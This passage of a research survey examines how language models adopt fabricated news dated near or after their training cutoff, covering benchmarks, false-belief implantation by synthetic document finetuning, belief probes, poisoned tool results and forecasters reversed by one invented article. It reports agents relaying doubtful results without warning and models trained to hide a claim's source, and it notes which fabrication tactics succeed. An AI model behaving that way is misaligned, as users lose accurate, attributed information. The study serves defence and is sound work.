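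Verify tells models both to check the passage and to give it priority, and these instructions seem to work against each other. To separate them, the researchers ran more prompts on the 902 most recent questions. Telling models to give the passage priority without checking it raised adoption to about 97 percent in all five models tested. Adoption was lower under Verify in all five, by 2 percentage points for o4-mini and 17 for Llama 4. So checking seems to reduce adoption, and giving the passage priority increases it. The prompts also differ in other wording, which may account for part of the effect.

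Another prompt asked models to weigh the passage against their own knowledge and to prefer that knowledge if the passage seemed wrong. It lowered o4-mini's adoption rate from 82 to 69 percent, the largest reduction for any model on these questions, but changed the other four models' rates by about one point or less. Lai and Huang did not run this prompt on true passages, so o4-mini may simply have declined more often.

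The researchers also tried a stronger warning, telling models that the passage might be deliberately misleading and that their own knowledge took precedence. This worked well for events before the cutoff. GPT-5.1's adoption of false claims fell from 33 to 13 percent on questions it could answer, and in all five models the rate of correct answers from true passages changed by less than one point. The warning can't help much with events after the cutoff, because the model has no knowledge of them to trust. The researchers tested it on those events only with o4-mini, whose adoption fell from 82.3 to 75.2 percent and whose correct answers from true passages fell by 2.5 points.

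DeepSeek-V3 could not answer 59 percent of the earlier questions alone, and on these the warning reduced its adoption of false answers from 92 to 69 percent. If the warning had reduced its use of true passages on these questions equally, its overall rate of correct answers would have dropped by about 13 points. That rate hardly changed, so DeepSeek-V3 could probably tell many true passages from false ones on questions it had failed to answer. This makes it more plausible that partial knowledge, rather than a special trust in recent dates, explains the differences in GPT-5.1 and o4-mini.

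The date of an event does not always show whether a model can answer a question about it, because a few of the later questions are about things the models could have learned in training. Without a passage, o4-mini correctly gave October 14, 2025 as the date Microsoft would end support for Windows 10, which the company had announced years earlier. Under Verify, it gave the false passage's date of October 2028 instead.

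### One falsehood, with and without a date

FutureBench compares different events before and after the cutoff. Two older benchmarks come closer to testing the same falsehood with and without a date. One of them, CONFLICTBANK, by Su and colleagues, includes the false claim that the actress Anne Hathaway won a Hugo Award, a science fiction prize, and a dated version in which she receives it on April 20, 2033.

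All twelve models kept their original answer less often when the false passage had a date. Llama 2 70B kept its answer 7.8 percent of the time with a date and 9.5 percent without one. The difference is small, and the date may not be the cause, because a language model wrote a separate passage for each version. For example, the undated Hathaway passage is a news report with quotations, while the dated one reads like a chapter from a biography.

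Su and colleagues also tried adding the year to the question. When Llama 3 70B had both a true and a false passage, making questions more specific lowered the share of original answers from 68 to 8 percent. That average also covers questions that added a description of the person instead of a year, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the year. And if a question asks which award Hathaway received in 2033, the passage about 2033 is the one that answers it, so using that passage fits the question and doesn't necessarily show that the model accepted a false claim.

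Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, built a larger benchmark, MisBench, in much the same way. They first showed models a false passage and asked whether it was misinformation. All twelve models said yes more often when the falsehood had a future date. These are the percentages for single facts that the models knew:

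| Model | Undated falsehood | Falsehood with a future date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.4 | 99.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.2 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.9 | 94.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 34.6 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.2 | 36.3 |

The pattern was the same for facts the models did not know. For instance, GPT-4o identified 88 percent of undated falsehoods about such facts and 99 percent of dated ones.

Models probably recognized the passages as invented because of their dates. One passage describes, in the past tense, how a designer enrolled at Stanford in May 2039 and graduated in 2043, which no genuine biography could contain. Invented news from last month lacks this flaw, so the results are weak evidence of how well models would detect it.

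These detection rates also cover only false passages, so a model that called everything misinformation would score 100 percent. This is a concern with recent news. In a test of forecasting systems, *One Fabrication Is Enough* found that models labeled 92 to 100 percent of invented articles as fabricated, but also 20 to 68 percent of genuine passages.

Models used false passages even when they were able to identify them as false. When Peng and colleagues gave models a single false passage and asked the underlying question, every model kept its correct answer less than 20 percent of the time, counting only responses that gave either that answer or the planted one. Models were especially likely to follow undated falsehoods and those that changed the description of the person. Su and colleagues found the opposite for dated claims, although both groups built their passages in nearly the same way,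 so the effect of a future date seems to depend on details of the test.

The models in both benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier and are now mainly of historical interest. Repeating the tests on newer models would not solve the main problem, which is that the tests use dates in 2033 or 2039 instead of recent ones. A model has no reason to defer to anyone about events in the next decade, though it has good reason to defer to a user about last month.

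### Changing only the date

Other researchers have changed only the date on a text, though without planting false claims. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models sort 100 passages by relevance for each of 129 search queries. They then added a false publication date to every passage and had the models sort them again. The passage in last place was dated January 1, 2025, and each passage above it was dated one year earlier than the one below it, back to 1926 for the top result.

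All seven models moved passages with newer dates up the ranking. The average date in the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the query set, and one passage moved 95 places. Larger models generally shifted less. The figures in years depend on how the dates were spaced. They were exactly one year apart from one place to the next, so a shift of 4.8 years means that the passages in the new top ten came, on average, from about five places further down.

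Fang and colleagues also tested pairs of passages that human judges had rated as equally relevant. They added a 1980 date to the passage a model preferred and a 2025 date to the other. Qwen2.5-72B then changed its preference in 9 percent of cases, Qwen2.5-7B in 12 percent, Llama 3 70B in 21 percent and Llama 3 8B in 25 percent.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with recency. Adding any text to a passage can alter a close decision, and since the preferred passage always got the old date, every change counted as a preference for the newer one. The ranking test has a similar weakness. The top passages initially had the oldest dates, so almost any reshuffling would make the top ten newer. Giving both passages the same date, or reversing the dates, would have shown how much of the effect was due to recency. The dates of passages ranked 11th to 20th also rose consistently, which the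 design did not guarantee, and this suggests that recency caused at least some of the effect.

Even so, this preference is about relevance, not truth. It could still help a fabricator, because a model that ranks search results helps decide which pages another model will read. An invented story with a fresh date may be more likely to reach the second model's context, whether or not the date makes the story more believable. The experiment also compares new dates with old ones in general, so it can't show whether models treat the cutoff itself as a dividing line.

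A more tightly controlled experiment shows that a date can strongly affect a model's answer. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page. One example asks for a hockey player's team on July 16, 2025. The older version lists the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one lists the Boston Bruins. Each version came with the date of its last edit and a "collection date", the date someone downloaded it, which does not indicate which version is more current.

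The researchers then swapped the two collection dates, July 16 and July 17, and changed nothing else. When the older version had the date that matched the question, correct answers fell by 38 to 51 points in five open models. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77 to 28 percent correct. Telling the models not to choose by collection date barely helped. The swap had only small effects on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in tests with Wikipedia pages, so this may be mostly a weakness of smaller or older models.

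The open models tended to choose the version whose date matched the one in the question, even when the other version had the later collection date. A fabricator would therefore do better to match the date a user is likely to ask about than to use the latest possible date. The two dates are often the same, since people usually ask about the present.

### The experiment still to run

The direct way to test whether a recent date makes a claim more believable is to give a model the same sentence with no date, an old date and a recent date, in both true and false versions. No published study appears to have done this, though some have used parts of the design. *Believe It or Not* (2025) uses separate groups of false facts from before and after the cutoff, and Sutradhar and Roger add a true counterpart to each of their false facts. But the groups contain different facts, so a difference between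 them could come from the subject as easily as from the date. In *Believe It or Not*, for example, one false fact from before the cutoff is about a golfer's career, and one from after it is about Indonesia's application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

Changes of chief executive would make good test material because they happen at a fairly steady rate and companies announce them. Suppose a model's cutoff is mid-2025. The researchers could collect companies whose chief executive resigned in March 2022 but not in March 2026, and others whose chief executive resigned in March 2026 but not in March 2022. They would then give the model the sentence "The chief executive of [company] resigned in March 2022" for every company, and repeat it with March 2026. Each sentence would be true for one group and false for the other, with only the company's name changed. For false versions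 of the undated sentence, the researchers could use companies with no resignation in either period.

To separate the effect of the date from the effect of ignorance, most of the companies should be so small that the model has learned almost nothing about their executives. The researchers could check this by asking about the real resignations of March 2022 without giving hints. If the model recalls 5 percent of them, M in the earlier formula is 0.95, and failing to recall a resignation is only slight evidence that it didn't happen. In the chief executive example, that failure lowers the probability that a report is true from 0.59 to 0.58. A model that accepted claims about 2026 much more often than claims about 2022 would therefore be responding to the date rather than to gaps in its knowledge.

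Testing a second set of companies, all large and well known, would show the effect of ignorance. For these companies, the model's training should lead it to reject most false claims about 2022, but not those about 2026. If acceptance rose between those years for the large companies but not for the small ones, ignorance would explain the result. An equal rise in both groups would suggest that the date itself was the cause.

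The undated sentence also helps separate the effect of recency from that of detail, since any specific date may make a claim sound more credible, just as a precise address might. Comparing the undated sentence with the 2022 one would show how much detail alone contributes, and comparing the 2022 and 2026 sentences would show how much recency adds.

Experiments on recency should keep the current date in the prompt fixed. *The Date You Didn't Set* found that changing this date altered some answers to ordinary test questions in every model tested, even when both dates were plausible. With extreme dates, Llama models sometimes gave refusals that mentioned the conflict with their cutoff. Researchers who changed the current date to make the same event seem older or newer could mistake these effects for a response to the claim.

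The model should also be free to answer in its own words. When it must answer in one word, as in FutureBench, researchers cannot tell whether it accepts the resignation or would only report the user's claim and add that it cannot confirm it. Researchers could count these responses separately and do the same for true claims, where needless doubt is also an error.

FutureBench allows a complementary test that keeps the date fixed and varies the model's knowledge. The training data of models with later cutoffs will cover the 2025 events in its questions, and Lai and Huang recommend rerunning the same questions and passages on those models. If adoption falls only for questions that a newer model can now answer, that would point to missing knowledge as the cause. If it also falls for 2025 events that the newer model still cannot recall, the date's position relative to the cutoff may itself matter.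 New models differ from old ones in many other ways, so the best comparison would be between two versions of one model, trained with the same methods and differing mainly in where their data end.

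## Repeating a claim, attributing it and believing it

A model that answers a question with an invented name does not necessarily believe it. Suppose Paul Dreyer runs Norvik, a shipping company, and a user pastes in a fake article stating that Elena Marsh replaced him in March 2026. The model's training data end in 2025. It could accept the article in three senses:

- **Repeating.** The user asks who runs Norvik, and the model answers "Elena Marsh."
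- **Attributing.** The model answers, "According to the article you pasted, Elena Marsh took over in March 2026."
- **Believing.** The user asks for help preparing for a meeting with Norvik's management. Without mentioning the article, the model suggests explaining the contract's history, because the chief executive is new. If the user objects that Dreyer is still in charge, the model insists that he has left.

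The adoption rates in FutureBench measure only repetition. "Belief" here describes how a model behaves, and implies nothing about whether it has a mind.

### Implanting false facts

The most detailed tests of whether models believe false claims are in *Believe It or Not*. The researchers wanted to know whether developers could change what a model takes to be true, which would be useful in safety research. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time, in four classes:

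| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air |
| Events before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Events after the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Bashar al-Assad failed in December 2024 |

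In reality, Kansas voters rejected the amendment, and Assad's government fell.

For each fact, the researchers prepared a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true, then compared ways of getting the model to accept it. One way was prompting, which left the model itself unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions that presented the fact as true, and the researchers kept the most effective one.

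The main alternative was synthetic document finetuning, which trains a finished model further on documents written by another model. For each fact, the researchers spent about $80 generating 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treated the fact as true. They trained the model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They also tried editing the model's stored associations directly, which worked poorly on all the tests.

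Prompting resembles a user or a retrieved page supplying invented news. Training on synthetic documents is closer to false reports entering a later model's training data, though here the false documents made up half the data, a far larger share than a fabricator could hope for.

### Three tests of belief depth

The researchers use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They measured it in three ways.

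**Use in related tasks.** One false fact was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both prompted and trained models usually relied on the false fact in such tasks, although obvious falsehoods worked less well. The request for help with the Norvik meeting is the same kind of test.

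When challenged, trained models mostly kept the false belief, while prompted models often gave it up. In one test, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. The trained model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed, by 52 to 48 percent. The prompted model answered correctly that voters had defeated it. In other tests, the researchers asked the model to find the error in a text, or had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the false claim over four turns.

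The prompted model could do this because it had learned the real result in training. It has no such information about events after its cutoff. If the user challenges the claim about Marsh, the model can only name Dreyer, the last chief executive in its training data, or say that it lacks the information. It would have the same two options if the appointment were genuine, so dropping the claim when challenged would not show that the model had detected an invention.

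Other text in the context may also change answers more than the prompting in this comparison did. In a separate test, the researchers presented the same false account in several forms. It changed answers least when it was in the developer's instructions and most when it appeared to come from a web search.

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the statement the model is processing is true. The researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements. These probes then classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true, whether the researchers had implanted them through prompting or training.

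A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers had implanted 20 false and 20 true facts by training. They used probes to look for a consistent difference between true and false statements that also held for a subject the probe had not seen. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. They probably missed these because the model had stored little or nothing that contradicted them. However, the test covered only one small model and a handful of events, and a more complex probe might have found a difference.

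Probe results also need careful interpretation when the claim is in the context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a ready-made conversation in which a model talks about its own consciousness. At the start, a probe rated "no" as the more factual answer to whether the model has conscious experiences. By the end, it rated "yes" as more factual, even though Gemma had not written any of the conversation. Ratings for basic science questions barely changed.

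Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be adapting to a role. If so, a probe that classifies "Marsh runs Norvik" as true could be detecting that the model is going along with the conversation. They also found a much weaker effect when the text was clearly presented as a science fiction story. Clearly labeling a claim as someone else's report might similarly limit the change, but they did not test that.

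### False events that looked plausible from the start

For events after the cutoff, Llama often agreed with the false version before the researchers had implanted anything. *Believe It or Not* attributes this to the researchers' choice of newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising. The false version was usually that the event had not happened, which seemed more likely. In late 2024, few people expected Assad's government to collapse within days, so a model choosing between the two accounts on plausibility alone would pick the false one.

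Outdated knowledge probably contributed too. Assad was president when Llama's training data ended, so an answer that describes him as president fits the false version better than the true one. The scoring could count that answer as agreement with a false claim the model had never seen.

The untrained model also declined to answer about half of the direct questions about these events, citing its training cutoff. After training on the false documents, it still declined about 20 percent. The researchers left these refusals out of their scores, which makes the two models look more alike than they were. For example, if 80 percent of each model's answers matched the false version, that would be 40 percent of all questions for the untrained model and 64 percent for the trained one.

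These results are weak evidence of how easily a model would believe a fabricated update. The false version of the Syrian story keeps things as they were, whereas a fabricated update announces a change. A preference for continuity makes a model more likely to believe that Assad survived and less likely to believe that Marsh replaced Dreyer. There are also only five events, so one odd case can noticeably affect the results. The published list of false facts includes the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which happened, so the list may give the true version of that event by mistake.

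The blog post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes a small experiment that did use an invented change. The experiment probed two small Llama 3 models, one with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one with 8 billion. One of the false claims was that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, after the end of the models' training data. Before any training on the claim, the probes gave it a probability of 0.94 in the smaller model and 0.85 in the larger one. So an invented change can also look plausible in advance, at least when it is a kind of discovery that astronomers make fairly often.

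Training on false documents raised those figures to 0.99 and 0.94. But the figures for statements that should have become more likely as a result, such as that schools had updated their science curricula, rose by only 0.05 in the smaller model and fell by 0.06 in the larger one. The models may have learned the claim without inferring its consequences. The test covered only one claim, though, and the author trained the probes on statements about Spanish vocabulary, so they may not work well on astronomy.

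### Crediting the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger tried to combine the convenience of prompting with the depth of training by creating one model that would treat any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt as something it already knew. They trained Qwen3-8B on about half a million examples covering 1,025 facts. Most of the examples were documents preceded by the relevant fact in the tag. They then tested the model on facts it had not seen in training.

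Under their main measure, a response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never named the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. The untrained model almost always failed this test because, when it went along with a false fact, it usually wrote where the fact had come from. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9 percent in the untrained model to 86 percent in a version trained on 10,000 facts.

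The model's belief rate came close to that of models trained separately on each fact, at least on questions about consequences and rough estimates. Events after the cutoff were the exception on every test of related tasks, because the model kept attributing them to its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger explain the difference by the model's lack of prior information about these events. Without that information, the prompt is the only possible source.

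That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because some of the other facts were also new to the model. Many of the subtle falsehoods concern theorems and effects that do not exist, such as the "Steinmann thermal compression effect" in geology. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the model treated falsehoods of this class as its own knowledge nearly as often as separately trained models did. The date itself may therefore matter, since a model can recognize that its training data does not cover February 2026 but can't easily recognize that an obscure effect is missing from it. However, the model also has a good deal of general knowledge about geology, which may make an invented effect easier to absorb than an isolated piece of news.

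Some of the later events were also hard to believe for reasons unrelated to their dates. In one, physicists at CERN announce a "chrono force" that acts only on particles moving faster than 90 percent of the speed of light. A plausible invented event, such as a change of chief executive, would be a fairer test of the date's effect.

The training did sometimes work on recent events. One invented fact was that Tom Hanks had retired from acting in February 2026, at 67, to run a pottery business in Maine. When a user asked about his upcoming films, the trained model wrote in its reasoning, "I remember that in February 2026, he announced his retirement." It then named his studio and the town it was in, neither of which was in the prompt. It also did not flag the wrong age, although Hanks was born in 1956 and would have been 69. A reader would find this answer harder to question than the original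 claim because it omits the source and adds new details.

### Easy to repeat, harder to absorb

In *Believe It or Not*, invented events dated after the cutoff were the hardest to distinguish from real knowledge, yet Sutradhar and Roger found them among the hardest to pass off as the model's own knowledge. The results differ mainly because of how the model received the claim. Training on thousands of documents about an event changes the model and leaves it with something like an ordinary memory. When the claim is in the prompt, the model has a source it can cite, and it needs one because the event is dated after its training cutoff.

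This suggests that a model can easily repeat recent news in its context but absorbs it less easily. The high adoption rates for later events in FutureBench are compatible with that.

A model can also lose a claim's source in training even when the documents carry a warning. *Believe It or Not* describes an experiment in which every training document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in the obvious falsehoods but had little effect on the more plausible ones. The model could recognize the documents as false when asked directly, so it had understood the warning but did not apply it while learning. If someone publishes a fact-check that repeats a fabricated story, a later model might learn the story better than the correction.

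It is uncertain how far the finding about prompts extends to ordinary use. Sutradhar and Roger used models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The largest tended to attribute the false facts to the prompt more often. It acted on them in about 90 percent of responses, but did so without citing the source in no more than 20 percent. If this pattern holds at larger sizes, attribution will be more common in leading models, but one model is too few to establish a trend.

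The tag is also unlike anything in a normal conversation, where people mention news in passing or paste in articles, and search tools return whole pages. When Sutradhar and Roger rewrote the facts as news articles and policy documents inside the tag, the share of responses in which Qwen3-8B acted on the fact without citing it fell from 77 percent to about 40 percent. An article is easy to refer to, so someone inventing news who wants the model to adopt a claim as its own might do better with a casual remark.

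In a further stage of training, they rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming its source. The model then cited the source less often, but they point out that it may have learned to leave out the source without believing the fact any more than before. The same could happen in commercial models if the people who rate their answers prefer confident statements to ones that begin "according to."

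### When attribution protects the reader

Attribution is most useful to someone who can judge the source. A reader who learns that the news about Marsh comes from a company press release can reasonably trust it more than if it came from an anonymous post. If the claim came from the user, "as you mentioned" adds no information, but it at least avoids confirming something the model has not checked. A citation can also make a claim look better supported than it is, as Search Assist's link to ABC News did with the rabies story.

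Models also sometimes drop the attribution from their final answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks, by corrupting the results of their web searches and other tools. Agents often adopted the wrong content, even on questions they answered correctly without tools. In some cases their reasoning included doubts about the result, but they still passed it on to the user without a warning.

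Long reports create a similar risk. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) studied research agents, which run many searches before writing a report. The researchers prepared 5,933 pieces of misleading information that other models had consistently identified as such. Limited exposure to them could still lead the agents to include the false conclusions in their final reports. By then, a claim from one dubious page may be a premise in a longer argument, and a reader who sees only the conclusion won't know which source to doubt.

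Attributing a claim doesn't prevent harm if the model acts on the claim before anyone reads the attribution. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a confidential contract to Norvik's chief executive, and the agent finds the fake article, which includes an email address for Marsh. If the agent sends the contract to that address, the fabricator receives it, even if the agent accurately records that it got her name from the article.

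"The article reports that Marsh took over" is an accurate sentence however unlikely the appointment is, but the decision to send the contract depends on that probability. Sending it is justified only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. In the earlier example of a new chief executive, the odds that the report was true were about 1.46 to 1, so sending the contract is worthwhile only if the harm from reaching an impostor is less than about one and a half times the benefit of reaching the right person. For a confidential document, the harm is probably far greater than that.

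A model's statements about a claim may also be a poor guide to its actions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions on political questions and gave them tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position. They repeated both after the models had researched political and historical figures online. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 1.7 percent of cases and its choice of action in 9.9 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 9.5 and 23.6 percent. The study tested opinions rather than reports of events, but a model could likewise describe the news about Marsh cautiously and still address the contract to her.

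Agents do better when they can check a claim against a record. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), users asked agents to act on a record, sometimes adding that nothing else depended on it. A search result could show that this claim was false. When the claim was false, 27 agents went ahead in less than a third of runs, compared with about two thirds when the user made the same request without the claim. Stating the claim apparently gave the agents something to check. The newest models usually opened the underlying records and never acted on a false claim.

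An agent with access to an official company register could check Marsh's appointment in the same way. If the agent's only record is the fake article, the check will confirm the claim.

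## Fabricated articles in systems that forecast from the news

A forecasting system takes a question about the future, such as whether a company's shares will rise next week, searches for recent news and gives a probability. Its training data cannot contain that news. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured how much the news helps a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, the system scored 0.116 without search and 0.085 with it.

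Sometimes one report should change a forecast almost completely. On June 27, 2025, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would release its Grok 4 model just after July 4. The market's probability of a release before the end of the year jumped to between 95 and 99 percent, and xAI did then release the model. A forecaster that distrusted all news from after its training cutoff would have missed this update.

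Forecasting is therefore a hard test of deference, because a model cannot ignore recent news. It must also use a claim rather than just repeat it. A model answering a question can add "according to the article," but it cannot attach that attribution to a numerical forecast such as minus 2 percent.

The systems are also good enough for people to rely on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The top system, from Cassi AI, writes its own search queries and retrieves up-to-date news. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison is approximate.

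### One invented article

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (November 2026) tested how a single invented article affects systems that forecast from the news. The researchers used 183 questions about stock returns and 308 yes-or-no questions about sports, politics and economic releases, mostly from prediction markets. All forecast dates were in 2026, and the researchers saved real news from the two weeks before each date in fixed archives. The five models were Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. Without search, none could answer any of about 20 questions on dated events from 2026.

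For each question, the researchers first chose a direction, then had a model that was not being tested write an article about an invented event that supported it. The stock articles gave no price figures and no forecast, so the system had to work out what the event implied. The other articles could include numbers and invented quotations but could not state the outcome. The researchers searched the web for real reports of the stock events and reviewed the articles by hand.

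The system had to forecast how Disney's shares would move over five days from June 26, 2026. The average of its eight forecasts was initially a gain of 1.4 percent. Its own search then found an invented article claiming that the Federal Trade Commission had fined Disney $2.5 billion over its streaming bundles, and the average changed to a loss of 2.4 percent. One of the eight forecasts was a loss of 3.5 percent. Its rationale listed the fine first among several new risks and gave them more weight than a record opening for *Toy Story 5*.

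The main measure is the reversal rate, the share of forecasts that disagreed with the article and then switched to agree with it. When the researchers placed the article at the top of the context, it reversed 82 percent of opposed stock forecasts and 74 percent of opposed forecasts on the other questions. Rates for individual models ranged from 75 to 97 percent on stocks and from 73 to 77 percent on the other questions. The rate was 88 percent for politics and 83 percent for economic releases, but only 51 percent for sports, perhaps because one piece of news rarely decides a match.

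A fabricated article can reverse a forecast even when the forecaster thinks the article is probably false. Suppose a forecaster expects Disney to gain 1.4 percent if the fine is invented and to lose 3.5 percent if it is real. Its average forecast turns negative once it puts the chance that the fine is real above 29 percent.

Many stock forecasts were also close to zero, where a small change can flip the sign. Rerunning the system with no invented article reversed 17 percent of them. But weak forecasts do not explain the main result, because one article also reversed 76 percent of forecasts on the 83 questions where the system's earlier forecast contradicted the article and was large enough to act on.

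The system's average accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. The stock forecasts got the direction right 48 percent of the time without the article, no better than a coin toss, and 52 percent of the time with it. Accuracy fell from 50 to 15 percent when the article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46 to 86 percent when it pointed the right way. The two effects canceled out because the fabricator did not know what the market would do.

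### Forced reading and the system's own search

Those reversal rates apply when the article is already in a system's input. To test separately whether each system's search would find the article, the researchers added it to the archive and let the system search as usual.

A simple system that searched once and forecast from five passages found the article for 17 percent of stock questions. The researchers also rebuilt two deployed systems from their published descriptions. One of the researchers, Bradly Stadie, helped build the original AIA Forecaster, in which ten agents search separately and a supervisor reviews their forecasts. xAI's Grok system averages eight independent forecasts, each with its own searches. In the table, which gives percentages, "found" means that at least one agent or run retrieved the article.

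| Questions | AIA: reversed when forced to read | AIA: found | AIA: reversed after own search | Grok: reversed when forced to read | Grok: found | Grok: reversed after own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 54 | 88 | 33 | 93 | 90 | 41 |
| Sports | 31 | 88 | 22 | 33 | 85 | 26 |
| Politics | 63 | 98 | 63 | 77 | 97 | 74 |
| Economic releases | 62 | 89 | 46 | 69 | 83 | 57 |

Both designs found the article about 90 percent of the time, because many agents with different queries cover far more of the archive than one query does. After their own searches, the two systems reversed 33 and 41 percent of the opposed stock forecasts, well below the roughly 74 percent implied by multiplying that 90 percent by the 82 percent reversal rate. Some of those reversals are noise, since even a system that averages eight forecasts reverses about 9 percent when it runs again.

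The gap between finding the article and following it probably arose because other agents and passages diluted the article's influence. In the forced test, every agent had the article at the top of its first search results. In the search test, the article counted as found even if only one agent retrieved it, and the other agents' forecasts could outweigh that agent's. Each AIA agent also read about 22 passages, compared with five in the simple system. Politics was an exception, since its reversal rates were nearly the same in both tests.

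The choice of model mattered more than the design. With Grok 4.20, both deployed designs reversed more than 90 percent of opposed stock forecasts in the forced test. With the three models that ran every experiment (Gemini, GPT-5.6 and GLM), one design reversed 54 percent and the other 60 percent.

I would not assume that the real products find invented articles 90 percent of the time. Each archive held only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages, while an invented story on the open web competes with far more pages. The rebuilt systems also lacked the companies' own search engines. The researchers did not test live systems because that would have meant publishing fake financial news, but public search tools have picked up invented pages, as happened with the rabies story.

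### Whether the falsehood made the difference

Any new document might change a forecast, so the researchers ran a control that replaced the invented article with a genuine one. The genuine article changed 22 percent of stock decisions ("up", "down" or "too small to act on") and 17 percent of the other decisions, compared with 64 and 52 percent for the invented article. They conclude that the fabricated claim, rather than the added document, causes the effect.

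The control shows that adding a document explains only a small part of the effect, but the rest may not be due to falsehood, because the two kinds of article differed in other ways. A model had written each invented article to push the answer in one direction. For stock questions, the researchers kept only the invented articles that had moved another model's forecast as intended. The genuine article was one from the same weeks that the system had not retrieved, and it may have had little to do with the question. A better control would use real news that matters as much as the invented event, such as Musk's announcement about Grok 4.

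Two other experiments suggest that whether the articles are true makes little difference. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, added invented articles to forecasting questions. Five articles that favored "yes" moved 74 percent of the forecasts that had been below 0.5 to above it, while five balanced articles moved 30 percent. Since all the articles were false, their slant accounted for the difference.

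In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) instead varied whether similar claims were true. They invented a world of people, decided which facts about them were true, and showed models news reports of true and false claims. Models accepted both at nearly the same rates. After a single report, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93 percent of the false claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro 64 percent, while no model accepted more than 1 percent without a report. The models had no way to tell the true claims from the false ones, but the same is true of news from after their cutoff.

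Models probably follow any strong claim that bears on the question. Lu and Zhang noticed that their forecasters also made large errors when real coverage pointed the wrong way, as with a reported letter of apology from Volodymyr Zelensky to Trump. Simply making models less responsive to striking news would therefore also make them less likely to update on accurate reports.

None of these experiments varied the date of the claim. They show how much a report influences a model that has no information about the event, but not whether a recent date adds to that influence.

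### Doubt that did not reach the forecast

The models could express doubt about the invented articles when asked. The researchers showed four models 975 passages one at a time, gave the date, and asked whether each passage was fabricated. The models answered yes for 98 percent of the invented passages and 46 percent of the genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the most genuine passages as fabricated and GLM-5.3 Flash the fewest, but GLM was the only model to miss any invented passages.

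The researchers describe this as an inability to verify. That description is fair because even a high detection rate is of limited use when fabrications are rare and most flagged passages are genuine. But when told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They may have relied partly on how the passages were written rather than on the events described, because a language model wrote all of the invented articles.

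Very little of this suspicion appeared in the forecasts. A model judged whether the short explanation given with each forecast relied on the invented event and whether it questioned the event. In the simple system, 95 percent of the forecasts relied on the event and 6 percent questioned it. Among the AIA agents, 77 percent relied on it and 4 percent questioned it.

One reason is that the models were doing a different task. The question about fabrication came in a separate conversation, so the forecaster did not have the answer. The forecasting prompt included a warning that evidence "may be incomplete or unreliable," but it was mainly a request for a prediction, and it included an instruction never to refuse to give a number. A model asked how a $2.5 billion fine will affect a share price has reason to think about cash flow, but less reason to look for signs of fakery than a model asked directly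 whether something is fake.

The AIA supervisor's doubts about an article could also fail to affect the final forecast. In 29 percent of the forced runs, the supervisor noted that the event appeared in only one wire report or was missing from other coverage. But its forecast replaced the agents' average only when it was highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. A supervisor that isn't sure whether an event happened will rarely be highly confident about the forecast, so the system falls back on the average of agents that mostly accepted the article.

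The restriction exists because Alur and colleagues found that a model free to weigh the individual forecasts gave too much importance to outliers and did worse than a simple average. When the supervisor did override the average after the system's own searches, it usually made the forecast worse. It did so in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast toward the invented article, which its own searches had returned. Giving the supervisor more power would help only if it discounted events reported by only one source.

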